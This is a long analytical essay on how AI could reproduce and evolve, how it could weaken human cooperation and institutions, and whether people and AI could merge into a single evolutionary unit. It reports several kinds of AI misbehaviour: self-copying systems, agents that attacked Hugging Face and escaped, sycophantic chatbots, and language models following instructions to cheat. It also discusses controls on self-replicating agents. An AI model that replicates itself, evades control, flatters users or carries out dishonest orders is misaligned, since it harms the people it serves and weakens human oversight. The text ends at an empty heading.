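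Müller and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that AI systems can copy themselves without being explicitly told to. They concede that this is not yet a result of evolution, which would also require heritable differences that led some copies to leave more descendants than others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved as they did because of their training and their task, and nobody has reported successive generations in which agents that were better at escaping replaced those that were worse. Neither case is an example of natural selection, though both make it easier to believe that AI systems could reproduce uncontrollably in future.

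### Controls on AI replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that AI reproduction remain under central human control. This would be difficult for open-weight models, since nobody can recall every file people have already downloaded. It would also give whoever ran the central authority great power over everyone else's software. A ban on releasing self-reproducing agents is narrower and would not require an authority to approve every ordinary copy.

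Such a ban requires a way to recognise the agents it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI system has become evolvable enough to control. They would assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, code or other traits persist from one version to the next;
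- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting its own tools;
- whether something favours some variants over others, such as a test score, sales or the ability to avoid detection;
- whether it has access to its surroundings, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or a robot.

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions, with copying listed separately. The fifth affects how far a lineage could spread. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, so that if a fault appeared in one agent, investigators could find related agents. Before release, a developer would have to show that an agent could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and that people could revoke its permission to run and shut it down.

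These requirements are sensible, but most of them are prohibitions rather than measurements. Many ordinary coding assistants already keep notes, write their own tools and use a web browser, and a company may start a hundred instances of one in a morning. Such an assistant would show some sign of all five properties while people still decided which version to use. Regulators could try to measure the average number of successors that each copy leaves without human approval. If that number stays below one for every variant, no lineage can keep growing by itself, however many copies the company chooses to run.

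Competitive pressure would work against some of these controls more than others. A firm loses little by promising that its agents will not rent computers for themselves, but it would lose much more by giving up agents that keep memory between tasks or improve their own tools.

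## Cooperation between people when machines can replace them

AI systems could change how people treat one another even if they stay under human control. When a machine does a person's job, or gives help that a friend would have given, others have one less reason to stay on good terms with that worker or friend. How much this matters depends on why people cooperate.

### Nowak's five rules

Biologists say that someone cooperates when they give something up so that somebody else benefits. Natural selection seems to work against this. If helpers and non-helpers meet at random, the non-helpers do better because they receive help without giving anything up. They become more common until no helpers are left, even though everyone would have been better off in a population of helpers. Relatives share genes, so selection can favour helping them, but people also cooperate widely with non-relatives.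 *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* recounts that evolutionary social scientists once found this deeply puzzling.

In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak set out five mechanisms that can sustain cooperation, with a rule for each. In these rules, b is the benefit to the person helped and c is the cost to the helper.

| Mechanism | Helping can last if | Meaning of the other letters |
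|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | r is relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | w is the chance that the same two individuals will meet again |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | q is the chance of knowing another individual's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k is the average number of neighbours each individual has |
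| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is the largest size a group can reach, and m is the number of groups |

Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, so c/b is one third. Selection can then favour helping a sibling but not a cousin. It can favour helping neighbours in a network if individuals have fewer than three neighbours on average. If groups can grow to ten members, selection between groups can favour helping only when there are more than five groups.

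Direct reciprocity works when the chance of meeting again is above one third. Two people who each help as long as the other does gain 2 each per meeting. If the chance of another meeting is always one half, they meet twice on average and each gain 4. Someone who takes help and never returns it gains 3 once and then nothing, so helping is the better choice. If the chance of another meeting is only a quarter, the helpers meet 1.33 times on average and each gain 2.67, which is less than the cheater gains.

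Real people often don't keep accounts like this. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) describes "need-based transfers", in which people give to a partner in need without creating a debt. But these transfers also work as a kind of insurance, which is worth less to someone who never expects to need help.

### When a machine can do the favour

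Suppose two neighbours drive each other to the airport. After each trip, there is an even chance that one of them will need another lift before somebody moves away. Then a self-driving taxi service opens and handles three in five of these trips. The chance that there is a next trip and a neighbour does the driving is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. There is also a 0.3 chance that a taxi handles the next trip, after which the same odds apply again. The chance that the neighbours will ever help each other again is 0.2/(1 − 0.3), or about 29 per cent. This is below one third, so by Nowak's rule the favours can no longer last.

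Closer relationships are much harder to undermine. If the chance of another trip were 90 per cent, the taxi would have to take over more than 94 per cent of trips to have the same effect.

The taxi also makes a favour worth less. A lift that is worth 3 to a stranded passenger is worth only 1.5 if she could take a taxi for 1.5 instead. Helping then requires a two-thirds chance of meeting again. She is better off for having the taxi, and the only loss is whatever else the favours supported, such as having a neighbour who would notice if she fell ill.

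Technology can also strengthen cooperation. Online ratings raise q, the chance of knowing someone's reputation, which allows strangers to rent their homes to one another. AI could raise q further by checking a stranger's record, or lower it by filling websites with fake reviews.

### Experiments with assisted driving

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested whether a machine could weaken reciprocity between two people. Pairs of online participants remotely drove robot cars in a game of chicken, where a driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves. For example, a driver might earn 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 for swerving, and nothing if both go straight and block the road. Drivers who take turns going straight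 would then average 2.5, while two who always swerve would get 2.

Each driver's car braked automatically, steered automatically, did both, or did neither. Some drivers could also send messages. The published dataset, *Chicken game with safety assistance*, covers 150 pairs, with 15 in each condition.

According to a summary by Sony CSL, a Sony research laboratory, automatic braking made people give way more often. Automatic steering made them put their own interests first and prevented reciprocity from developing, even after the researchers switched it off. Messaging didn't solve the problem, because drivers with automatic steering hardly used it. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the assistance supports or replaces people's own decisions.

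The steering system made an agreement between the drivers unnecessary, because the car would avoid a crash anyway. It did not lower w, the probability that two people meet again, since each driver kept the same partner throughout. A machine can therefore weaken reciprocity even between people who still see each other every day.

Fifteen pairs per condition is a small sample, but a second experiment by an overlapping team supports the same conclusion. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) studied 120 pairs who drove either physical robot cars or virtual ones. Physical cars led people to communicate more and to return favours. When the cars also steered themselves, people became more self-interested, and this outweighed the benefit of using physical cars.

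### Flattering chatbots

Chatbots can also affect cooperation by advising people during a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51 per cent of 2,000 internet forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

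They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Flattery reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined disputes, and by 10 per cent in the real ones. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI system made no significant difference. An earlier preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggests that flattery had this effect because the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

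The live conversations were the most realistic test and had the smallest effect, about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. They also compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so the experiments don't show whether people would behave better without a chatbot. But participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that selects models by how often users return may therefore spread flattery without intending to, much as the charges for tokens spread wrong answers in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

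### Experiments in which AI helps

Other experiments have found that AI can make people more cooperative. In a collective-risk dilemma, group members each decide how much to pay into a common fund, and if the fund misses its target, everyone is likely to lose what they kept. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated their decisions to artificial agents. One possible reason is that an agent with fixed instructions will not stop paying out of resentment when another member contributes little. The same paper cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present, so the effect probably depends on whether the machine represents a person or replaces one.

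AI can also mediate between people. In "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had a language model draft statements for small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred the model's drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

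These experiments are good evidence about how particular designs affect individuals over a short time, but much weaker evidence about governments and companies. An institution can change because a rival displaces it or because new managers replace its staff, even if nobody inside it has become more selfish. To predict how institutions will treat people, it is more useful to know what they need people for.

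### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has three main premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition favours institutions that spend less on people.
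4. Institutions' care for people can therefore erode without anyone intending it.

People influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Workers receive about 60 per cent of income in the American economy, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so firms must employ people and please them. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

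The evolutionary argument has also been applied to culture. Beliefs and practices that ruined the community holding them tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful they could become. This limit weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas on their own. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users spread its conversations online, the text entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could then make another company's model behave like Sydney.

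Workers could become richer while directing a much smaller part of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. For example, if an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and workers' share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, their earnings rise from 60 to 100. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

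### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by analogy with the "resource curse", the tendency of some states to neglect their citizens when most of their revenue comes from oil or minerals. They argue that if AI did most of the work, companies and governments would have little reason to invest in ordinary people. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago compared advanced AI to coal and oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine, because a few wealthy actors would control it.

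Drago and Laine describe how firms might replace their staff with AI, a process they call "pyramid replacement". They imagine an AI system that works 20 per cent faster than a junior employee, does the job 10 per cent better and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee. Firms would first stop hiring juniors, then dismiss them, and then replace each higher layer of staff as the systems improved. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and the value of personal relationships could slow the process.

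Kulveit and colleagues worry more that nobody will be in charge, while Drago and Laine worry more about the people who will hold power. Drago and Laine are also more hopeful. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Drago and Laine recommend protecting society against AI disasters, giving ordinary people AI that makes their own work more valuable, and making institutions more democratic. On their website, The Intelligence Curse, they warn that the institutional reforms would not be stable without the economic ones. Drago's stake in Workshop Labs gives him a commercial interest in this conclusion too.

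### Whether institutions serve the people they need

History only partly supports the premise that institutions serve people because they need those people. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people's labour and treated them with extreme cruelty. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work. Institutions also support people whose labour they don't need. Public pensions are among the largest items of government spending in most rich democracies, although most pensioners have stopped working. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to grow old. But workers pay for those pensions, so this example does not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

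Some states with great resource wealth still serve their citizens. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and saves most of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana discovered diamonds soon after independence in 1966, has held regular elections since, and in 2024 peacefully voted out the party that had governed since independence. Both cases count against the claim that resource wealth inevitably corrupts a government. They are weaker evidence that governments would still serve their citizens if AI could replace them, because both governments still need their citizens to work and pay taxes, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil.

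Qatar is a closer comparison. It has no income tax on wages, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens are well off and receive free schooling and health care, but they have little political power. In 2024 the country abolished elections to its advisory council after holding only one. The foreign workers have far fewer rights than citizens, even though the state needs their labour.

Statistical studies disagree about how typical this is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data going back to 1800 in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011) and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, which supports Drago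 and Laine's concern about control over AI.

### Law, voting and the power to refuse

Laws and elections could protect people who are no longer economically useful. A court can enforce a child's inheritance although the child does no work, and each citizen has one vote whatever they earn. But somebody has to carry out the court's order or make a defeated government leave. When right-wing officers seized Berlin in March 1920, many civil servants refused to obey them, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within a week. This resistance would have achieved much less if machines had run the ministries, trains and power stations.

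A set of 13 experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, offers some evidence on whether machines would refuse as people did. Participants saw ten die rolls, and the higher the numbers they reported, the more money they earned. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reports to a machine, honesty depended on how they instructed it:

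- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50 per cent were honest when they chose example data for it to learn from.
- About 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure includes some mild cases, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, but the pattern also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to state the lie explicitly.

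In later experiments, participants wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. The human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in a tax task where cheating took money from the Red Cross. The most effective way to make the models refuse was to add an explicit ban on the particular lie at the end of the instructions. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

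Misreporting a die roll for a few cents is very different from suppressing a protest, but the experiments point to a change in who can refuse an order. When a government relies on thousands of officials, each of them can refuse, but if it relies on copies of one model, refusal may depend on whoever writes the model's rules. A legislature could require a human signature on every arrest warrant without putting the country at much of a disadvantage in trade or war. It would be harder to keep people in charge of weapons that have to react within seconds.

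### Ownership and the cost of supporting people

If people owned shares in AI companies or in a public fund, they could receive an income without working, but only for as long as institutions enforced their right to it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so.

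Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem without solving it, because citizens who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. This is a strong objection to relying on redistribution alone. It is weaker where ownership is spread among many funds and private holders, because a government would have to override many separate rights to cut everyone off.

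The premise about competition is more convincing for firms than for states, because a state cannot normally dismiss its citizens the way a firm can dismiss employees when a machine becomes cheaper. Generosity might also cost a state very little. If AI made an economy a hundred times larger, keeping the same number of people at their old standard of living would take about 1 per cent of its output. If a country that reinvests everything grows by 10 per cent a year, and one that spends 1 per cent on its people grows by 9.9 per cent, the first economy would be only about 5 per cent larger after fifty years.

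This calculation leaves out land, which AI cannot multiply, and it assumes that supporting people doesn't slow down decisions about anything else. It shows only that a government could afford to support its citizens, not that it would want to. But it suggests that competition may not force states to care less for their citizens, and that citizens could prevent this decline while they still have influence.

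### Whether people would lose influence before they reacted

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such gradual scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because displaced workers would at first still have votes, savings and the ability to strike, which they could use to interrupt the advance. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that companies which profit from replacing people would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, though only after millions of people had died.

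Kulveit answered other doubts in a 2025 essay, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches". He complained that people who are asked how humans would keep economic power tend to appeal to the state, and when asked about the state, they appeal to something else. It is fair to ask for an account of all the institutions together, but his complaint does not show that they would all fail together. A society might need only one of them to keep working long enough to repair the others.

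Another possible answer is that reliable AI advisers could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI system do what its user wants is not enough, because competition could still push users towards an outcome none of them wants. For example, an adviser may tell a manager that replacing her staff will weaken workers everywhere, but that her firm will fail if she keeps them.

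People would need to notice the change early, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of income that goes to AI and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Labour's share of American income has stayed close to 60 per cent for more than a century, so a steep fall would be easy to see. A decline in the number of officials who could refuse an order would be much harder to notice.

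## Cooperation and merger between people and machines

If institutions come to rely on AI systems instead of people, much will depend on how those systems treat people. Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection favours selfish AI, concluded that most of the mechanisms that support cooperation among people would not make AI cooperate with us. Some biologists think people and machines could form a much closer relationship, reproducing together as a single unit.

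### Hendrycks on reciprocity, kinship and groups

Hendrycks expects reciprocity between people and AI to last only while people have something to offer. An AI system far more capable than any person might not need people to return its favours or think well of it. He compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens.

A much weaker partner can still be useful. In Mozambique, birds called honeyguides lead people to wild bees' nests. The people take the honey and the birds eat the wax. Economists make a more general argument, known as comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 50 buildings, while a person can write one report or inspect five buildings. For each inspection, the AI system gives up two reports, but the person gives up only a fifth of one. If the AI system gives the person one report for each inspection the person does, both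 gain, even though the AI system is better at both jobs.

This gain depends on the AI system's time being scarce. If running another copy costs less than feeding a person, its owner will run another copy. Similarly, people in parts of Africa stopped following honeyguides once they could easily buy sugar. Reciprocity may therefore continue after AI surpasses people, but it does not guarantee anyone a living.

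Kinship seems an even less promising basis for cooperation between people and machines. Hendrycks points out that people are more closely related to cows than to any AI system. But two copies of the same model are identical, so under Nowak's rule for kin, selection would favour one copy helping another whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. Hendrycks therefore expects AI systems to favour one another over people.

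Hendrycks's argument from kinship holds only if help between copies of an AI leads to more copies. At present, companies decide how many copies to run. Selection by people can also produce help between non-relatives, as when breeders chose sheepdogs that helped shepherds. The argument is therefore strong for AI that reproduces without human approval and weak for AI under directed selection.

Hendrycks argues that group selection would favor groups made up only of AI systems over groups that include people, unless the people added something of value. Competition between groups can also make their members hostile to outsiders, as it does in chimpanzee troops.

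However, an outside authority can change which groups win. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Rainey's colleagues put mixed communities of the two in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities and used two small samples from each to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had completely displaced the red one after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived.

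The red bacteria survived because the researchers kept discarding communities that were losing them. A government could do something similar by giving contracts only to firms with human directors, but competing states have no authority above them to do this. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against Hendrycks's argument for firms than for countries.

Hendrycks also considers whether a sufficiently intelligent AI system would become kind through reasoning. This would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that the AI system acts on them. If each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about 50 per cent. Developers can still try to train AI systems to be considerate, whether or not morality is objective. Hendrycks sees more promise in well-designed incentives,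 an artificial conscience, and coalitions of cooperative AI systems that restrain selfish ones. He mainly argues that people will have to build cooperation deliberately and should not expect it to evolve by itself.

### The complex cell and major transitions

Some of the closest cooperation in nature began between unrelated organisms. More than a billion years ago, an archaeon and a bacterium formed a partnership that became the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which release energy from food. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, while the cell's nucleus has about 20,000 that carry instructions for proteins. Mitochondria cannot live outside the cell, and a human egg could not develop into a child without them.

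Biologists call this a major transition, an evolutionary change after which units that once reproduced separately reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Selection can then act on the whole, so cells whose parts work well together leave more descendants. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* distinguishes "egalitarian" transitions between unrelated partners from "fraternal" transitions between relatives, such as the cells that formed the first animals. A merger of people and AI would be egalitarian because the partners are unrelated, but that would not mean they had equal power.

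John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions in 1995 with a list of eight, ending with the language of human societies. They also emphasised changes in how living things store and transmit information. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that the list lacked a single principle. Language changed what people could teach their children, but it did not merge people into a larger organism that reproduces as a whole.

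Many researchers now count a change as a major evolutionary transition only if it produces a new kind of evolving individual. According to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, this definition excludes both language and sex. Whether AI qualifies depends largely on the definition used. If a new way of storing and transmitting information is enough, AI may already be part of a major transition, as writing and printing might be. But if a transition requires a new individual, people and AI would have to reproduce together to qualify.

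### Rainey's inherited devices

Rainey argues that people and AI devices could become one unit of selection without any change to human genes. People already vary, have children and resemble their parents. Devices vary too once their software has learned from different owners, and they can affect their owners' health and choice of partner. But devices have no offspring, so Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. Each family line would then consist of people and software inherited together. Families that left more children would become more common, and so would the software that had helped them.

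Rainey calls an arrangement like this a scaffold, because outside circumstances supply what the partners lack. His example is a pond where mats of microbes grow around separate reeds. When one mat collapses, cells from another can colonise its reed, so mats leave descendants before any cell has evolved a way to make new mats. Longer-lasting mats tend to spread, and their cells may later evolve a life cycle that doesn't depend on the spacing of the reeds. Similarly, he expects people and devices to become so dependent on each other that the law would no longer be necessary.

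He thinks human societies are very unlikely to become like beehives, because people would gain too much by breaking rules that stopped them from having children. Inherited devices avoid this problem. He argues that AI differs from hammers, which also affect survival and pass from parents to children, because it can learn from its owner and respond immediately. AI and its owner could therefore adapt to each other much faster.

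Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable". The copying could happen soon, but selection between families would be slow. Suppose one family in a thousand has software that raises its number of surviving children by 5 per cent. Even if every child inherited the software perfectly, these families would take about 142 generations, or some 4,000 years, to become half the population. If the software doubled the number of surviving children, they would still take about ten generations.

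Software would probably not stay the same for that long. If updates replaced a tenth of the inherited information each year, only about 7 per cent would be left after 25 years. When a company sends the same update to millions of families, it also removes the differences that selection needs. Rainey's law would therefore have to protect inherited software from updates, which few parents would want if the new version were better. It would also have to cover cases where two parents have different software. Rainey suggests that inheritance from one parent would work best, as with mitochondria, because competing lines of software could otherwise harm the child.

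### New individuals that begin as tools

The complex cell formed from two lineages that already existed, whereas people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that a product or tool could still become part of a new individual. He calls a transition "autogenic" if parents begin passing to their offspring something their lineage has produced, and the lineage and its product then evolve as a unit. He thinks biologists could easily overlook such a transition because the new part would look like an ordinary tool.

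Contagious cancers show that an organism can produce a separate evolving lineage. One began in the cells of a single dog thousands of years ago and has spread from dog to dog ever since. It did not merge with its hosts, so it is not a precedent for an old lineage and a new one becoming a single individual.

The paper describes three routes by which AI might change human evolution:

| Route | How the AI continues | Do people and AI reproduce as a unit? | Result |
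|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure | Companies retrain and update it | No | Selection on people changes |
| Reproducing AI lineages | AI leaves its own descendants | Yes, if its lineages become reliably tied to human ones | A new individual could form |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass it to children | Yes, while the rule of inheritance holds | A new individual could form |

Today's language models broadly fit the infrastructure route, which can affect human evolution without a merger. In the comparable case of dairy farming, genes that let adults digest milk became common in several parts of the world after people began keeping cattle, but farmers and cows continued to reproduce separately. Rainey mentions a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only together with a particular AI system. This would tie people's reproduction closely to the system, but the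 combination of person and AI would still leave no descendants of its own.

He also applies the idea to businesses, which vary and compete but do not normally reproduce. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, the firm's owners could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and run a similar firm. Competition could then favour the systems that produced the most successful descendants. This seems more plausible than the inherited family device, because a firm can open a branch within months and already has reasons to do so.

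However, the employees would have children outside the firm, and those children would not inherit their parents' jobs. The people in such a firm would be more like a hermit crab's shell. The crab needs a shell that a snail has made, but it does not reproduce with the snail. A line of copied firms might evolve and select staff for obedience without people merging with AI in the strict sense.

Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg asked in a 2025 paper in *PNAS* whether people and AI could become one evolutionary individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a press release about the paper from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible division of roles in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many major evolutionary transitions involved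 a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable organisation.

Rainey argues in a 2026 paper that people could become an essential but subordinate part of a combined individual with AI, as mitochondria are in complex cells. In the partnership that produced those cells, the archaeon's side gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Having created the AI would not protect people, because selection on the combined individual would favour whichever arrangement left more descendants.

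### Symbiosis or domination

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, is more optimistic. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he describes AI as another major transition in a long history of partnerships. Earlier partnerships, in his account, include farming, which joined people with crops and animals, and the Industrial Revolution, which joined them with engines that burned fossil fuel. The partnership with engines supported a huge increase in the human population. He thinks the fear that AI will dominate people comes largely from our history as apes that compete for rank. AI systems have no reason to steal our food or mates, and they depend on people, crops and human culture even more than we do.

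Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote the April 2026 paper on evolvable AI, warn instead that a new transition could end with AI replacing or dominating people. Both sides accept the idea of major transitions, which Szathmáry helped to invent, but they partly mean different things by the term. Steam engines transformed human life, but engines and people never became a single reproducing individual, so Agüera y Arcas uses a broader definition than Rainey's.

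His point about dependence is a good reason to doubt that AI could do without people soon, but it would be much weaker if robots could run power stations, mine metals and make computer chips. Even a long partnership can end with one partner replaced. In several Japanese cicada species, a fungus has replaced bacteria that had supplied their ancestors with nutrients for millions of years.

The absence of rivalry over rank is even less reassuring, because one species can harm another without competing for status. Agüera y Arcas himself gives the example of wheat, citing the anthropologist James C. Scott's argument that growing grain damaged farmers' health and freedom for thousands of years. Once farming had allowed populations to grow, people could not easily return to hunting and gathering.

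He does accept that dependence makes people vulnerable. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space could disable electronics across the United States, and he expects many people would die as food and water supplies failed. In 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, the same pulse would not have been a catastrophe. If people could not switch off an AI system without similar losses, it would constrain them severely, whether or not it had merged with them.

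### Signs that a transition had begun

*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* uses the term "transition marker" for a property that is evidence that a major transition is complete. For the complex cell, one marker might be that genes needed by mitochondria have moved into the nucleus, so that mitochondria can no longer live alone. For people and AI, the marker would be a population in which neither could leave descendants without the other.

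To show that a transition had begun, researchers would need to find that children's AI systems resembled their parents' more than other people's, that differences between these systems affected how many children people had, and that those differences persisted over several generations. A simple comparison of families would be misleading because rich parents can buy their children better schools and health care as well as better software. Researchers could run a fairer test by randomly giving some volunteers' children a copy of their parents' system and others a new one, but the results would take decades.

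Firms that start new firms by copying an AI system would provide evidence much sooner. Researchers could record how often this happens, how closely the new firms resemble the old ones, and whether some lines of firms grow faster because of what they inherited. They would also need to check whether the human staff had any lasting tie to a particular line.

The early signs of a merger that Rainey and Hochberg identify are weaker. They point out that AI influences people's choice of partner, that people and AI affect each other through feedback, and that people increasingly depend on AI, but all of this could happen without a merger. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated that about 39 per cent of heterosexual American couples who got together in 2017 had met online. Dating software may therefore affect who has children with whom, but children do not inherit the software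 from their parents.

Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information. This is a kind of inheritance, but a child can delete the apps and still grow up to have children. Present evidence fits the infrastructure route, in which AI changes the conditions in which humans evolve, and gives little reason to think that humans and AI are forming a new evolutionary individual.

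### What a merged unit would preserve

A merged unit might not preserve what its human part values, because selection would favour whatever helped the unit leave descendants. Suppose one inherited AI system helps couples have the number of children they want, on average two, while another persuades them to have three. If all the children survive and inherit the system, the ratio of families with the second system to families with the first will grow about 58-fold in ten generations. This would happen even if the parents with three children were less happy.

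Numbers and stability are poor measures of how well the members of a successful partnership live. Agüera y Arcas observes that nobody considers battery chickens great winners just because there are so many of them. The stability that Hochberg mentions can also require sacrifices from the members. A honeybee colony can survive for years, but most of its summer workers live only a few weeks and never have daughters.

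People's values could still survive for a long time. Human genes have been under selection throughout history, yet people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and often have fewer children as their countries become richer. They can do this partly because selection on people is slow. Parents and governments could notice that an inherited AI system was making families unhappy and change it long before selection had much effect.

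How easily they could do so would depend on who controlled the rule of inheritance. Rainey worries that a state or religious group might use inherited devices to push people towards its own goals. Parents would then pass on values that neither they nor their child had chosen, and the state or group might also forbid them to change the software.

A law could give every adult the right to replace or erase an inherited AI system. This would prevent a complete merger, because people could discard the system and still raise children. They would lose few of AI's benefits, since they could use the same software without having to pass it on.

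## Where competition could take civilisation in the long run

A country that guarantees its citizens the right to erase an inherited AI system might grow slightly more slowly than one that does not. The difference would hardly matter over a few decades, but over thousands of years it could determine which country's way of life survives, unless somebody ends the competition or the slower country can safely ignore it.

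### Assadi's evolutionary future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves every side a little dissatisfied does not count, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election. The definition is neutral about value, so an evolutionary future could turn out well. Gradual disempowerment would be one route to such a future, since people could lose their influence without anyone deciding that they should.

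Assadi's precedent is the spread of agriculture. Farmers got more food than hunter-gatherers from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than foragers, and the geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody could choose for humanity.

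Ancient DNA supports part of this account, since descendants of farmers from Anatolia replaced much of Europe's earlier population. But in some places foragers took up farming gradually, presumably because it suited them at the time. It is also hard to know what foragers would have chosen if they had known that farming would eventually lead to vaccines as well as famines. The spread of farming is good evidence that competition can change how nearly everyone lives, but weaker evidence that nearly everyone would have refused the change.

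People today often accept a competitive disadvantage. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, most people now live far above subsistence, so they can afford things that do not help them compete, but income per person must stop rising if fixed resources can produce only limited wealth. Population growth could then push incomes back down. Second, technology has changed too quickly for any set of institutions to remain the most competitive for long. If people ever ran out of useful steps into the adjacent possible, selection would have time to eliminate less competitive institutions.

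### The arithmetic of slow selection

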